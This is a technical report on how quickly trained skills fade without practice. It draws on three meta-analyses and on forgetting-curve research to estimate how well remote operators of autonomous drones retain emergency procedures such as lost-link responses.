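# Retention curves for rarely practiced emergency procedures and what they imply for remote operators of autonomous aircraft

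## Which contingencies fall to a remote operator, and how skill retention is measured

Skill decay is the loss of trained skill through lack of use. Psychologists study it by teaching people a task, leaving them without practice for weeks or months, and then testing them again. The time between the last practice and the next attempt is the retention interval, and a retention curve plots performance against it. These curves matter most for emergency procedures, which people learn carefully but rarely use.

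Remote operators of autonomous aircraft are a recent addition to the occupations that rely on rarely practiced emergency procedures. A remote operator supervises one or more uncrewed aircraft from the ground and may have to intervene. Software does nearly all of the flying, and companies keep the operator partly to handle contingencies, which are abnormal events in flight, such as a lost control link, that have a prescribed response. Operators encounter fewer contingencies as aircraft become more reliable.

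Nobody appears to have published a retention study of remote operators. Estimates of how fast they forget therefore have to come from studies of other people doing other tasks, and the value of those estimates depends on how closely the tasks resemble the operators' own.

### The job in normal flight

*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of research on drone pilots, describes a common division of labour. Automation controls the aircraft, avoids collisions and follows the flight plan. The human plans and authorizes the flight, weighs risks, inspects and monitors. They share responsibility for recovering the aircraft.

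*Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, describes a course at NASA's Langley Research Center that prepared five ground-station operators to command a small eight-propeller drone beyond anyone's sight. Before take-off, the operator works through a checklist, reviews the waypoints and possible emergency landing sites, and programs the contingency settings, including the drone's response to a lost link. During flight, the operator mostly monitors the flight path, GPS signal, battery, vehicle health and nearby traffic, and gives only occasional commands. Much of the emergency response is therefore decided before take-off, when the operator has time and a checklist, but a mistake in the settings may go unnoticed until the link fails.

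The Langley operator watches one aircraft with help from a radar operator, an airspace monitor and a range safety officer. A commercial operator may supervise many more aircraft at once, with less help and different qualifications. Under the rule that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in 2025 for flights beyond visual line of sight, an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator would oversee each operation, and according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Some future operators may therefore never have learned the emergency drills that licensed pilots are taught.

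### The contingencies

Seven kinds of event may need a person. Langley's trainees practiced nine scenarios in a simulator, and those scenarios cover most of the list.

- Lost control link. The connection between the ground station and the aircraft fails. The next part of this section follows this case in detail.
- Degraded navigation. When Langley's drone loses GPS it begins a controlled descent, and wind can push it towards the edge of its permitted area. The operator has to work out its real position from radar and a separate tracking signal, then either let it land or cut the motors.
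- Conflict with other traffic. Onboard software steers away from aircraft that broadcast their position. An aircraft that broadcasts nothing appears only on a separate airspace display, and the operator must spot it there and order an immediate descent to 200 feet. Nobody on board can look out of the window, which is why the FAA's *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)* calls for some other means of staying clear of traffic.
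- Propulsion failure. With one motor out, the drone still flies, but badly. The operator must recognize the fault and bring the aircraft back to an approved site or end the flight. A rapidly draining battery poses a similar problem with a shorter clock.
- Diversion or off-site landing. Software at Langley scores landing sites by distance, size, expected reliability and the flight time left. The trainee's part is to judge when to use it, for example when an unexpected aircraft makes the planned route unsafe.
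- Flight termination. This is the deliberate ending of a flight after an unrecoverable failure. For Langley's drone it means switching off the motors and letting the aircraft fall, a decision that no one can take back.
- A weather closure that affects many aircraft at once. None of the nine scenarios covers it. Langley's limits include steady winds of 12 knots and gusts of 20, and a front that breaks such a limit can break it for every aircraft in the area. The FAA's proposal would let a delivery company fly up to 100 drones under a permit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That cap applies to the company, so one operator's share of the emergency depends on the supervision ratio.

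The weather closure differs from the other contingencies because no aircraft has failed. It is difficult because the operator must make many ordinary decisions quickly and in a sensible order. Contingencies can also occur together. In Langley's hardest scenario, the drone loses both control links and then meets another aircraft on its way home.

### A lost link, step by step

An uncrewed aircraft receives commands over an uplink and sends back its status over a downlink. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers, counts the failure of either one as a lost link. When the link is lost, onboard software flies a preprogrammed procedure, which should specify a route, altitudes, places to circle, and points at which to end the flight if recovery is not feasible.

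Langley's operators could send commands from a workstation or from a tablet on the cellular network, which would keep working if the operations room lost power or internet. When only the workstation link fails, the response is roughly as follows.

1. Notice. The operator sees that the readings have frozen, or that link strength and message rate have dropped. Losing only the uplink is harder to spot, because position and battery data can keep arriving and the screen may look healthy until a command has no effect.
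2. Diagnose. The fault may lie in the ground station, the radio or the aircraft. A look at the tablet tells the operator whether one link has gone or both.
3. Decide. Langley's standard procedure settles most of this step: after 15 seconds without the link, the operator must order a return to launch. The operator still has to consider whether traffic or a weak battery makes the return unsafe.
4. Command. The operator moves to the backup station and sends the return order. If both links have failed, there is no way to send anything, and the job becomes one of tracking the aircraft on the airspace display and telling the crew where it is.
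5. Verify. The operator checks on the tablet's map, and through the onboard camera, that the aircraft has turned and is heading the right way.
6. Tell air traffic control. The operator reports the failure, the aircraft's position and what it will do next. In a Langley flight this information goes first to the range safety officer.

A large aircraft that loses its control link can alert air traffic control by switching its transponder, the device that answers radar, to code 7400. The controller then looks up the aircraft's lost-link procedure and keeps other traffic out of its path. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested how much time this takes by having controllers handle simulated lost links. It varied the delay before the controller received the aircraft's intended route (one or four minutes)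 and the delay between that message and the aircraft's first turn (two or four minutes). With only two minutes before the turn, controllers often failed to enter the new route in time. The paper recommended delivering the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more before any turn.

In one version of the experiment, the drone's pilot read the route to the controller by voice. An operator who fumbles that call wastes the controller's time as well as their own. Participants strongly preferred to have the route delivered automatically. An advisory committee, in the FAA's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), also wanted every flight plan to include the control station's phone number. The timings come from controllers managing en route traffic, so they apply far better to large aircraft than to a delivery drone at 300 feet. Many small drones could not use code 7400 anyway, because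 the 2025 proposal would restrict flying with a transponder on, as Holland & Knight note.

### How a retention study works

Revesz and colleagues report that when two or three weeks passed between sessions, Langley trainees often showed signs of having forgotten parts of the earlier blocks and needed some reteaching. This is the instructors' impression of five people, not backed by scores, and it concerns material the trainees were still learning. The team recommends that future work measure retention. NASA's 90-day currency requirement obliges operators to keep their experience recent, but an operator can fly every week for a year without experiencing a lost link.

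A proper measurement could use the lost link as its task. Researchers could train 60 novices in a simulator until each meets a criterion, a fixed standard such as two faultless runs in a row. Without a criterion, a poor score six months later might mean only that the person never learned the procedure. Langley's instructors saw a version of this problem in some confident trainees, often those who had flown most recently. These trainees skipped steps and, when they had to explain each action aloud, showed a shallow or mistaken grasp of the systems.

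Researchers test each person right after training, then again after a period without practice, called the retention interval. Both tests use the same task and scoring, so comparing the results shows how much skill remains. Because testing is itself a form of practice, a careful team retests a different group at each interval, for example 20 people after one month, another 20 after three and the last 20 after six.

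Two further measurements make the result easier to interpret. A test before training gives the acquisition gain, the improvement from the start to the end of training. If the average score rises from 40 to 80 points and later falls to 70, people have lost 10 points, which is a quarter of the acquisition gain but only an eighth of the score at the end of training. Researchers can also let people continue after the first renewed attempt to see how quickly they recover the skill. This relearning can be fast, but only the first attempt counts for an operator whose link is failing.

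### The standardized mean difference

Studies score their tasks in points, seconds, errors or instructors' ratings, and nobody can average those directly. The standardized mean difference, written d, puts them on a common scale by dividing the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average at the retention test − average at the end of training) / standard deviation

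With an average score of 80 after training, 70 three months later, and a standard deviation of 10 on both tests, d = (70 − 80) / 10 = −1.0, where the minus sign marks a loss. If scores follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of the freshly trained group scored higher than the average person does three months later.

The same d can have quite different practical consequences, depending on the pass mark. If the pass mark were 65, about 93 percent of people would pass straight after training and about 69 percent would pass three months later. If it were 80, the figures would be 50 and 16 percent. So d does not give the share of skill that remains, and converting it into a chance of success requires knowing the standard that the task demands.

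The value of d also depends on its denominator. If the group had been more uniform, with a standard deviation of 5, the same 10-point loss would give d = −2.0. Some researchers who test the same people twice divide instead by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, that denominator shrinks from 10 to about 6.3, and d becomes about −1.6 with no extra forgetting. These choices matter when researchers estimate the loss per month with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies.

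Measured retention also depends on what the researchers scored. Accuracy measures count correct steps or errors, and speed measures record the time to respond or to finish. Mixed measures combine the two, for example as the number of correct steps within a time limit or as an instructor's overall grade. An operator who once sent the return command after 15 seconds and now needs 45, but still gets every step right, would show no loss on an accuracy measure and a large loss on a speed measure. A mixed score would show some loss but not whether it came from speed or accuracy. Speed is part of handling a lost link correctly, so accuracy scores alone would overstate the operator's skill.

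### Skill decay and inattention

An operator who fails to respond to a lost link may have forgotten the procedure, which is skill decay. An operator who remembers it may also fail to respond, either because they didn't notice the frozen display (inattention) or because they noticed it and assumed the software would handle the problem (over-trust). Inattention and over-trust can both occur even the day after training.

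A standard retention test mostly measures skill decay, because participants know they are being tested and will have to act. To distinguish forgotten steps from missed signals, researchers can point out a failure the operator has missed and ask them to carry on. An operator who then completes the remaining steps correctly had the skill but missed the signal, while one who stalls has forgotten part of the procedure. Scheduled refresher practice helps with forgotten steps but may do little for an operator whose attention drifts during the fourth quiet hour of a shift. A better alarm helps operators notice the failure but may do little for those who have forgotten the steps.

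The boundary is unclear in the first two steps of the procedure. Telling a weak link from a lost one takes practice, and that ability can fade, so a slow reaction may come from either cause. Langley's course directly trained judgement about automation. In one scenario, the software began to avoid another aircraft, and the trainee had to decide whether its manoeuvre was enough or whether to take over.

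Accident records do not separate the causes of pilot error well. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* cites one analysis of an FAA database that attributed 13 of 274 drone accidents and incidents to poor situational awareness, the pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft. It also reports that skill errors are among the most frequent contributors to drone accidents. However, most of the analyses it draws on use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System or a related system, which counts lapses of attention and memory as skill-based errors, along with poor technique. A count of skill errors therefore cannot show how many pilots had forgotten a procedure and how many were not paying attention.

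## How much skill is lost per month, according to three meta-analyses

Three meta-analyses have estimated how much trained skill people lose without practice. In the newest and largest, the average loss is 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per month, so after about a year the average person performs roughly a full standard deviation below the level reached in training. Individual results vary widely around that average. The average is also for skills with a physical component, whereas a remote operator's work in an emergency is mostly mental.

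### What each analysis counted

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) collected 189 independent results from 53 articles. They included only studies in which adults learned work-related tasks or complex skills and then went through a clear period with no practice, not even mental rehearsal. They removed 11 extreme results and analysed the remaining 178. About 88 percent of these came from laboratory studies, in which people learned tasks such as typewriting, instrument flying, mazes and tracking (keeping a pointer on a moving target).

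*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) included only research relevant to organizational training. Its 111 independent effects, from 35 manuscripts, averaged −0.38, less than half of the −0.95 that Arthur and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues republished the analysis as a book chapter in 2013.

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, drew 1,344 effects from 457 reports, many of them recent medical studies. They included only skills with a motor component, so a test had to end in a physical action. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives more detail and counts 1,352 effects from the same number of sources. Tatel also included studies in which people had occasional chances to use the skill, which Arthur and colleagues had excluded. By Tatel's count,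 the two earlier analyses share only eight articles.

The literature mostly covers short intervals. Just over half of Arthur's results come from tests within a week of training, and only 8 percent from tests more than six months later. Wang included no intervals longer than 180 days. Even in Tatel's much larger collection, of the 493 retention intervals, 44 percent are shorter than a week, 29 intervals are longer than six months, and 14 are longer than a year.

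### Loss by interval

Arthur and colleagues grouped their results into eight time bands and averaged d within each. Tatel later repeated this with the same formulas on studies published up to 1998, but included only motor skills and kept accuracy scores separate from speed scores. The figures below are average values of d, with the number of results in brackets.

| Time without practice | All skills (1998 analysis) | Motor skills, accuracy only (Tatel's rerun) |
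|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | no separate figure |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Time alone does not explain the 1998 figures. The average loss is 1.52 in the second week but only 0.65 between one and three months, and people do not regain a skill by neglecting it for longer. The likely reason for the smaller loss is that each band contains different studies, with different people and tasks, and a band with 13 results can easily include more of the tasks that are quickly forgotten. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between interval length and d, but they calculated it from only the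 eight band averages.

The evidence for the last band is especially weak, with three results from 275 people. Its average is −1.27 in the results table but −1.4 in the abstract. Arthur and colleagues also misdescribe it, writing that after a year the average participant performed at less than 92 percent of the earlier level. A d of −1.4 means that about 92 percent of freshly trained people would outscore the average person a year later.

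Wang's averages are also uneven, with a loss of 0.08 for intervals under a day and 0.24 to 0.84 for longer ones, and no clear linear relation to time. But in a regression in the same dissertation that considered several features of the studies together, the length of non-use was one of the main predictors of loss, along with the mental demands of the task and whether it followed a fixed sequence. Time therefore appears to matter, but averaging the results in each time band can hide its effect because the tasks differ.

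In the first week, the band with the most results in both analyses, Tatel's rerun found a loss of 0.13, while Arthur's original analysis found 1.01. The two differ even more at 91 to 180 days and beyond a year, but no average in those bands rests on more than seven results. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Several of Arthur's studies had people memorize nonsense syllables, which Tatel suggests may fade faster than a useful physical skill such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Task type may not explain the whole gap, because the rerun also covered other databases and found 241 results in all, compared with Arthur's 178. If it explains most of the gap, skills that consist mainly of remembering can decline a lot within days, and an average over motor skills will not show that decline.

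### A monthly rate

Instead of sorting results into bands, Tatel and Ackerman fitted a meta-regression: a line through all the results, which gives more weight to the more precise studies and uses the months since training to predict d. Tatel reports the line for accuracy scores as

d = −0.25 − 0.08 × months

The line for speed scores starts at −0.14 and the one for mixed scores at −0.58, and both fall by 0.06 for each month without practice. The starting value is the loss on the line at the moment training ends. It may be a sign that forgetting is fastest at the start, which a straight line cannot show.

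The average slope for accuracy is fairly well established, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.10 per month. The interval for speed is wider, 0.02 to 0.11, partly because only 69 of the 267 speed results come from tests more than a month after training. The two intervals overlap, so these data do not establish that accuracy fades faster than speed. Arthur and colleagues found a much bigger contrast, with average losses of 1.00 for accuracy and 0.32 for speed, but they pooled results from all retention intervals.

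The dissertation turns the three lines into predictions. It also estimates how much of the acquisition gain would remain:

| Months without practice | Accuracy: d | Accuracy: gain left | Speed: d | Speed: gain left | Mixed: d | Mixed: gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | 68% | −0.33 | 83% | −0.77 | 69% |
| 6 | −0.72 | 52% | −0.52 | 72% | −0.96 | 61% |
| 9 | −0.95 | 36% | −0.71 | 62% | −1.14 | 54% |
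| 12 | −1.18 | 20% | −0.90 | 52% | −1.33 | 46% |
| 24 | −2.12 | none | −1.66 | 12% | −2.07 | 16% |

In the published article, Tatel and Ackerman estimate that people lose half of their acquisition gain after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed performance.

The percentages come from comparing the average loss with the average gain from training. In the accuracy studies that measured the gain, training improved performance by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. A loss of 0.72 after six months is 48 percent of that gain, so 52 percent remains. Mixed scores lose a full standard deviation sooner than accuracy scores do, but they take longer to lose half their gain because training improved them by 2.47 standard deviations. Most of the mixed results come from medical and dental tasks, where novices may start with almost no skill.

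This makes the percentages hard to apply to a particular course. Suppose again that lost-link training raises the average score from 40 to 80 points, with a standard deviation of 10. That gain is four standard deviations, far more than in the average accuracy study. If the trainees lose the predicted 0.72 standard deviations in six months, they drop about 7 points and keep 82 percent of their gain, not 52 percent. The averages also come from partly different sets of studies, and each uses its own standard deviation. The predicted d is the safer figure for judging an operator's readiness, if the pass mark and the spread of scores are known.

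The two later analyses give similar estimates for skill loss between three and six months. Tatel reports Wang's average for 90 to 180 days as −0.71, and the regression for accuracy goes from −0.48 to −0.72 over the same period. Arthur's figure of −1.39 is about twice as large, but it comes from only seven results.

### How widely the results spread

Time since training explains only 13.8 percent of the variance between accuracy results, 15.4 percent between mixed scores and 4.9 percent between speed scores. After the regression accounts for time, the true averages of the accuracy studies still differ with a standard deviation of 0.65. Researchers use the term heterogeneity for differences between studies that are too large for chance to explain.

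At six months the line predicts −0.72 for accuracy. By a rough calculation, about 95 percent of tasks should fall within 1.27 (1.96 × 0.65) of that value, or between about −2.0 and +0.5. That range runs from a loss of two standard deviations to performance slightly better than at the end of training.

The range is easier to judge as a pass rate. The trainees in the earlier example average 80 points after training, and about 93 percent of them reach the pass mark of 65 on the last day of the course. Six months later, the average prediction is that they would score about 73 points and 78 percent would pass. At the bad end of the range, they would average 60 points and 31 percent would pass, while at the good end they would average 85 points and 98 percent would pass. Someone designing a refresher schedule from the average prediction alone could not tell which of these cases applies to a lost-link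 drill. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve with an unchanged spread. The range is for group averages, so individual operators would differ further.

Some of the scatter comes from how researchers measured retention. In 378 of the 1,352 results, people did better on the retention test than at the end of training. Most of these tests took place within a week, when people may still have been learning, but 122 came later. Tatel suspects that many studies understate the true loss, because people recover some skill during the test or get unreported practice.

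People who feel rusty may also slow down to avoid mistakes, so their accuracy scores don't show the loss. In the 69 studies that reported both speed and accuracy, the losses in the two had a correlation of only 0.16. An operator's error count six months after training would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly that operator could send a return command.

### Which tasks fade faster

A moderator is a feature of the task or the study that changes the size of an effect. Arthur and Wang mostly compared average losses between types of task. Tatel also examined whether the monthly rate of loss differs, which is closer to what a training manager needs to know.

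The clearest difference is between laboratory tasks and real-world ones. Based on the coefficients in Tatel's appendices, accuracy falls by about 0.16 standard deviations per month on laboratory tasks and about 0.05 on real-world tasks. The overall figure of 0.08 averages the two, which is a reason to distrust it. Arthur and colleagues found almost no difference between natural and artificial tasks (−0.93 and −0.98), but they pooled all retention intervals in that comparison.

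The same appendices allow a separate line for each type of task. The values below apply to accuracy scores.

| Type of task | Results | Slope per month | Predicted d at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 275 | −0.16 | −1.08 |
| Medical and dental | 253 | −0.04 | −0.77 |
| Sports | 208 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Military and transport | 66 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Miscellaneous | 27 | −0.03 | −0.23 |

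Military and transport tasks matter most here because they include flying aircraft, driving, operating a squad radio and troubleshooting a gun turret. Their estimated slope for accuracy is flat, but it is based on few results, so the margin is roughly −0.09 to +0.08 per month. The true slope could be as steep as the overall average, but it is very unlikely to match the laboratory rate.

The line for sports rises slightly, which would mean that athletes improve without practice. This suggests that the data contain too few long intervals to estimate the slopes for individual categories reliably, so a flat line is weak evidence that these skills last indefinitely.

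Speed may be different. The 22 speed results for military and transport tasks give a slope of about −0.14 per month, steeper than the −0.11 for laboratory tasks. Taken at face value, the two slopes would mean that people still perform the right actions after several months but take longer. That would matter to a remote operator who has 15 seconds before having to order a return to launch. But the margin of error for speed runs from about −0.35 to slightly above zero, too wide to support a conclusion.

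Tatel included 131 unpublished accuracy results from dissertations, conference papers and technical reports. Their monthly loss was 0.09 smaller than in published studies, a difference as large as the average monthly loss itself. Military research often appears in technical reports, so the flat slopes for military and unpublished research may partly reflect the same studies. Tatel concludes that publication bias probably did not change the overall estimates much, partly because the unpublished accuracy results showed a larger average loss, even though it grew less over time.

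Skill at simple tasks fades faster than skill at complex ones, at least after the first few months. Two raters scored each task in Tatel's collection from 1 to 3 on several kinds of complexity, including the number of distinct steps. The coefficients imply that accuracy falls by about 0.10 per month for tasks with the fewest steps and 0.04 for those with the most. Mixed scores fall by 0.15 and 0.03, respectively.

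Complex tasks, however, show a larger initial loss. After three months, mixed scores are down about 0.98 standard deviations for complex tasks and 0.54 for simple ones. The two curves cross between six and seven months, after which simple tasks show the larger loss. Because the laboratory tasks also had far fewer steps on average, Tatel could not tell whether complexity or realism slows the loss.

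Wang also found less loss on tasks with more steps and on tasks whose conditions keep changing, but more loss on tasks that demand closer sequencing and timing. Tatel reports that Wang's average loss rose from 0.29 for the tasks least demanding in sequencing and timing to 0.45 for the most demanding. A lost-link response has few steps, and operators must complete them in a set order under time pressure, so its complexity may offer little protection against skill loss.

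Researchers have long suspected that fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, fade faster than continuous tasks such as steering. They call the former closed-looped and the latter open-looped. The evidence is mixed:

- Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with a loss of 0.71 for closed-looped tasks and 1.04 for open-looped ones. They suspected a confusion of causes, because 85 of the 120 open-looped results came from cognitive tasks, which showed more loss in general.
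- Wang found slightly more loss on closed-looped tasks (0.44 against 0.30).
- Tatel found no difference for accuracy. For mixed scores, closed-looped tasks declined by about 0.14 per month and open-looped tasks by 0.03.

Skills fade more slowly when people occasionally use them. In about a tenth of Tatel's accuracy results, people had some chance to use the skill between training and the retention test, and their monthly loss was smaller by 0.06. Mixed scores showed a similar benefit that fell just short of statistical significance, and speed scores showed no clear benefit. These chances included an earlier retention test, access to a simulator, or a hospital rotation that might bring the right kind of patient. For a remote operator, a real lost link would be such a chance, while uneventful flights would exercise only the parts of the procedure that normal flying also uses, such as reading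 the map or sending a routine command. The studies did not assign these chances at random, so some of the benefit may come from other differences between the studies.

Test conditions made the biggest difference in Arthur's analysis. The average loss was 0.94 when the retention test used the same setting and protocol as the original learning, and 2.07 when either had changed. Only four results came from changed conditions, far too few to trust the size of the gap, but its direction is worrying because a real contingency is unlikely to closely resemble the training session.

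Accuracy also fell faster, by 0.08 per month, in studies that had told people to be quick or to be both quick and accurate. Tatel doubts that instructions change the underlying skill and thinks it more likely that people balanced speed and accuracy differently when they returned.

### The mental part of the skill

The monthly rates all come from tasks with a motor component. Tatel excluded any test that a person could pass by speaking or by recognizing the right answer, so reciting an emergency procedure would not have counted. Tatel also excluded tasks such as letter detection and visual search, which the earlier analyses had included.

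Much of a lost-link response falls outside that definition. Noticing that the readings have frozen is close to visual search. Diagnosing the fault and deciding whether traffic makes the return unsafe are mental steps, and the report to air traffic control is speech. Sending the return order is a trivial physical action, and the operator is much more likely to forget which button to press, or when, than how to press it. A few tasks in Tatel's collection are more like a lost-link response, such as a menu-based computer task and the use of a command post system, but there are too few to estimate a separate slope for them.

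The two earlier analyses did include mental tasks, and both found greater skill loss in them than in physical tasks. In Arthur's, the average loss was 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. Wang found the greatest loss in tasks with moderate mental demands and minimal physical ones, which fairly describes remote supervision, and the least in tasks with strong physical demands and few mental ones. By Tatel's account of Wang's figures, performance on the tasks with the least loss actually rose slightly, by 0.23.

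Part of Arthur's gap between cognitive and physical tasks probably has other causes. In the article's breakdown, 83 of the 109 cognitive results came from artificial tasks, compared with 28 of the 69 physical ones. Accuracy measures, which showed about three times as much loss as speed measures, made up 87 percent of the cognitive results and 72 percent of the physical ones. Both imbalances would make the cognitive tasks look worse. Wang focused on workplace training, so artificial tasks are a less likely explanation there, which gives some support to the view that mental skills really are more fragile.

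Mental skills may also have an advantage because people can rehearse them without equipment. An operator can run through the lost-link steps during a quiet shift, for example. Arthur and colleagues expected cognitive tasks to fade faster only because they had excluded studies that allowed such rehearsal. Their comparison therefore fits an operator who never thinks about the procedure between courses better than one who reviews it every week.

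Arthur's and Wang's comparisons indicate that mental tasks tend to lose more than physical ones, but both average over short and long intervals together, so they can't supply the monthly rate for mental tasks that is missing from Tatel's rates. Using 0.08 per month for a lost-link drill therefore means assuming that noticing, diagnosing and deciding fade no faster than the physical skills behind that figure, but the limited evidence suggests they do.

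## The shape of the retention curve and how far it can be extended

Memory researchers have mostly found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. A constant loss of 0.08 standard deviations per month would instead mean that an operator loses as much in the tenth month without practice as in the first. The two patterns differ little within six months of training but greatly after a year or two, when an operator may face a first real lost link.

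### Three curves through one point

Three simple formulas could describe the decline. In each, R is the share of the acquisition gain that remains after t months without practice.

- Linear: R = a − ct. People lose the same amount every month. The line eventually drops below zero, which would mean that they perform worse than before training.
- Exponential: R = e^(−kt). People lose the same proportion of what they have left every month. The curve has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and never quite reaches zero.
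- Power function: R = (1 + t)^(−b). The proportion that people lose each month shrinks as time passes. Skill falls by the same proportion each time 1 + t doubles, so the four months from the third to the seventh cost as much, proportionally, as the two months from the first to the third.

If all three curves pass through 68 percent at three months, which is Tatel's estimate for accuracy, k is about 0.129 for the exponential and b is about 0.28 for the power function. One point does not determine a straight line, so the example uses Tatel's slope, which gives roughly R = 0.84 − 0.053t.

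| Months without practice | Linear | Exponential | Power function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 79% | 88% | 82% |
| 3 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 6 | 52% | 46% | 58% |
| 12 | 20% | 21% | 49% |
| 24 | below zero | 5% | 41% |

The line starts at 84 percent because the regression includes an initial loss. If the line started at 100 percent and still passed through 68 percent at three months, it would reach zero after about nine months.

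At one year, the linear and exponential curves predict almost the same retained skill, while the power function predicts more than twice as much. The time to lose half the gain also depends on the curve. *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives 6.5 months for accuracy, assuming linear decay, while the exponential in the table gives 5.4 months and the power function about 11.

### Where the curves come from

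Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, produced the first forgetting curve by experimenting on himself. He finished the work in 1880 and published it in 1885. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and relearned them. He measured savings, the share of the original learning time he no longer needed when relearning. According to *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015), his savings were 58 percent after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after 31 days.

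A single exponential cannot follow those numbers. Savings fell by about two fifths between 20 minutes and one day. If they had gone on falling by two fifths a day, almost nothing would have remained after two weeks. Popular accounts nevertheless often call his curve exponential. *Some data on the shape of the forgetting curve*, an online forum post, points to Wikipedia as an example. Ebbinghaus's formula of 1885 was in fact logarithmic:

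savings = 1.84 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

Here t is in minutes and the logarithm is base 10. Ebbinghaus had used a variant of the power function in an 1880 manuscript. He claimed only that the 1885 formula summarized his own results, and did not know whether it would hold for other people.

Murre and Dros repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros, then 22, as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists. They fitted several formulas to his results, to Ebbinghaus's, and to those of two people in an earlier German replication. The single exponential fit much worse than the others on all four data sets. The power function explained about 99 percent of the variance on average. A sum of two exponentials, one fast and one slow, did about as well after a penalty for its extra parameters.

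Both formulas come within about four percentage points of every savings score that Ebbinghaus recorded, and both give about 20 percent at 31 days. But with the same fitted values, the power function gives savings of 16 percent at six months and the two exponentials give 2 percent. A close fit to the measured intervals is therefore weak evidence for predictions at intervals several times longer.

The longest interval, 31 days, was the hardest to replicate. Savings were 21, 26 and 20 percent for three of the four people, but 4 percent for Dros. He had learned his 31-day lists early in the experiment, when he was learning faster, but correcting for this raises his figure only to about 14 percent.

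The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren proposed a power function of the form used above in the 1970s. *On the Form of Forgetting* (Wixted and Ebbesen, 1991) compared the power function with five alternatives, including linear, exponential and logarithmic functions, in tests of people recalling words, people recognizing faces, and pigeons picking out a matching stimulus after a delay. The power function described forgetting best in every case. None of these tasks is a drill with several steps, so they resemble the mental side of a lost-link response, such as remembering whom to call, more than the whole procedure.

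Matuschak, in *Forgetting curve*, an online note, gives a more general version that Wixted and Carpenter published in 2007:

P = m(1 + ht)^(−f)

P is the probability of recall, m the degree of initial learning, f the rate of decay, and h a scaling factor for time. The worked example set h to 1 per month without saying so. If h is 1 per day instead and the curve still passes through 68 percent at three months, it gives about 60 percent at 12 months and 57 percent at 24, compared with 49 and 41 percent in the table. So even if we knew that forgetting follows a power function, we could not predict skill at two years from one test at three months.

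### How averaging can change the shape

Researchers usually plot a group's average retention, and that curve can have a different shape from every individual's. Suppose half the operators in a group lose 1 percent of their remaining skill each month and the other half lose 27 percent, so that every operator forgets exponentially. The group's average retention is 68 percent after three months, 45 percent after 12 and 39 percent after 24, close to the power function's 68, 49 and 41 percent.

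The average flattens because the fast forgetters soon lose almost all their skill. In the first month the group loses 14 percent of its skill. A year later nearly all the remaining skill belongs to the slow forgetters, and the average falls by less than 2 percent a month, although nobody's rate of forgetting has changed. No operator is close to the 12-month average of 45 percent, because half have kept 89 percent of their gain and the other half have kept 2 percent. A training manager who saw only the average would schedule refreshers too late for half of them and probably too early for the rest.

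Averaging people who forget at different rates makes the group curve differ much from a single exponential only when those rates vary a lot. If half the group lost 10 percent of what they still retained each month and the other half lost 14 percent, average retention would be 68 percent at three months, 22 percent at 12 and 5 percent at 24, almost the same as a single exponential.

The curves of Ebbinghaus and Dros each come from a single subject, so averaging over people cannot explain them. But Murre and Dros point out that averaging over items has the same effect. Dros learned the first two and last three syllables of each row easily and the middle ones only barely, so his curve mixes well-learned and poorly learned material. The same could happen with an emergency procedure. If an operator remembers for years how to switch to the backup station but forgets within months which conditions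 make a return unsafe, the average score over all the steps will level off. The operator may still fail, because the response needs both.

### Why the meta-analysis kept a straight line

Tatel tested non-linear curves. They fitted speed and mixed scores no better than the line did. They fitted accuracy better, but the predicted skill rose at some intervals. Tatel rejected them because there is no theoretical or practical reason to expect people to improve without practicing.

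The decision is defensible, but Tatel's conclusion that procedural skills decline linearly with time is stronger than the data support. The retention intervals are mostly short, and 28 percent are two days or less. Within the first six months, the three curves in the worked example never differ by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation, much less than the typical difference between the accuracy studies. A regression on such data could easily fail to detect that the decline slows over time.

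The mix of studies also changes with the length of the retention interval, as it did across the 1998 time bands. Much of the newer research on long intervals comes from fields such as medicine, while many laboratory studies retest people within days. Averaging across different tasks, like averaging across different people, could create a bend in the curve or hide one.

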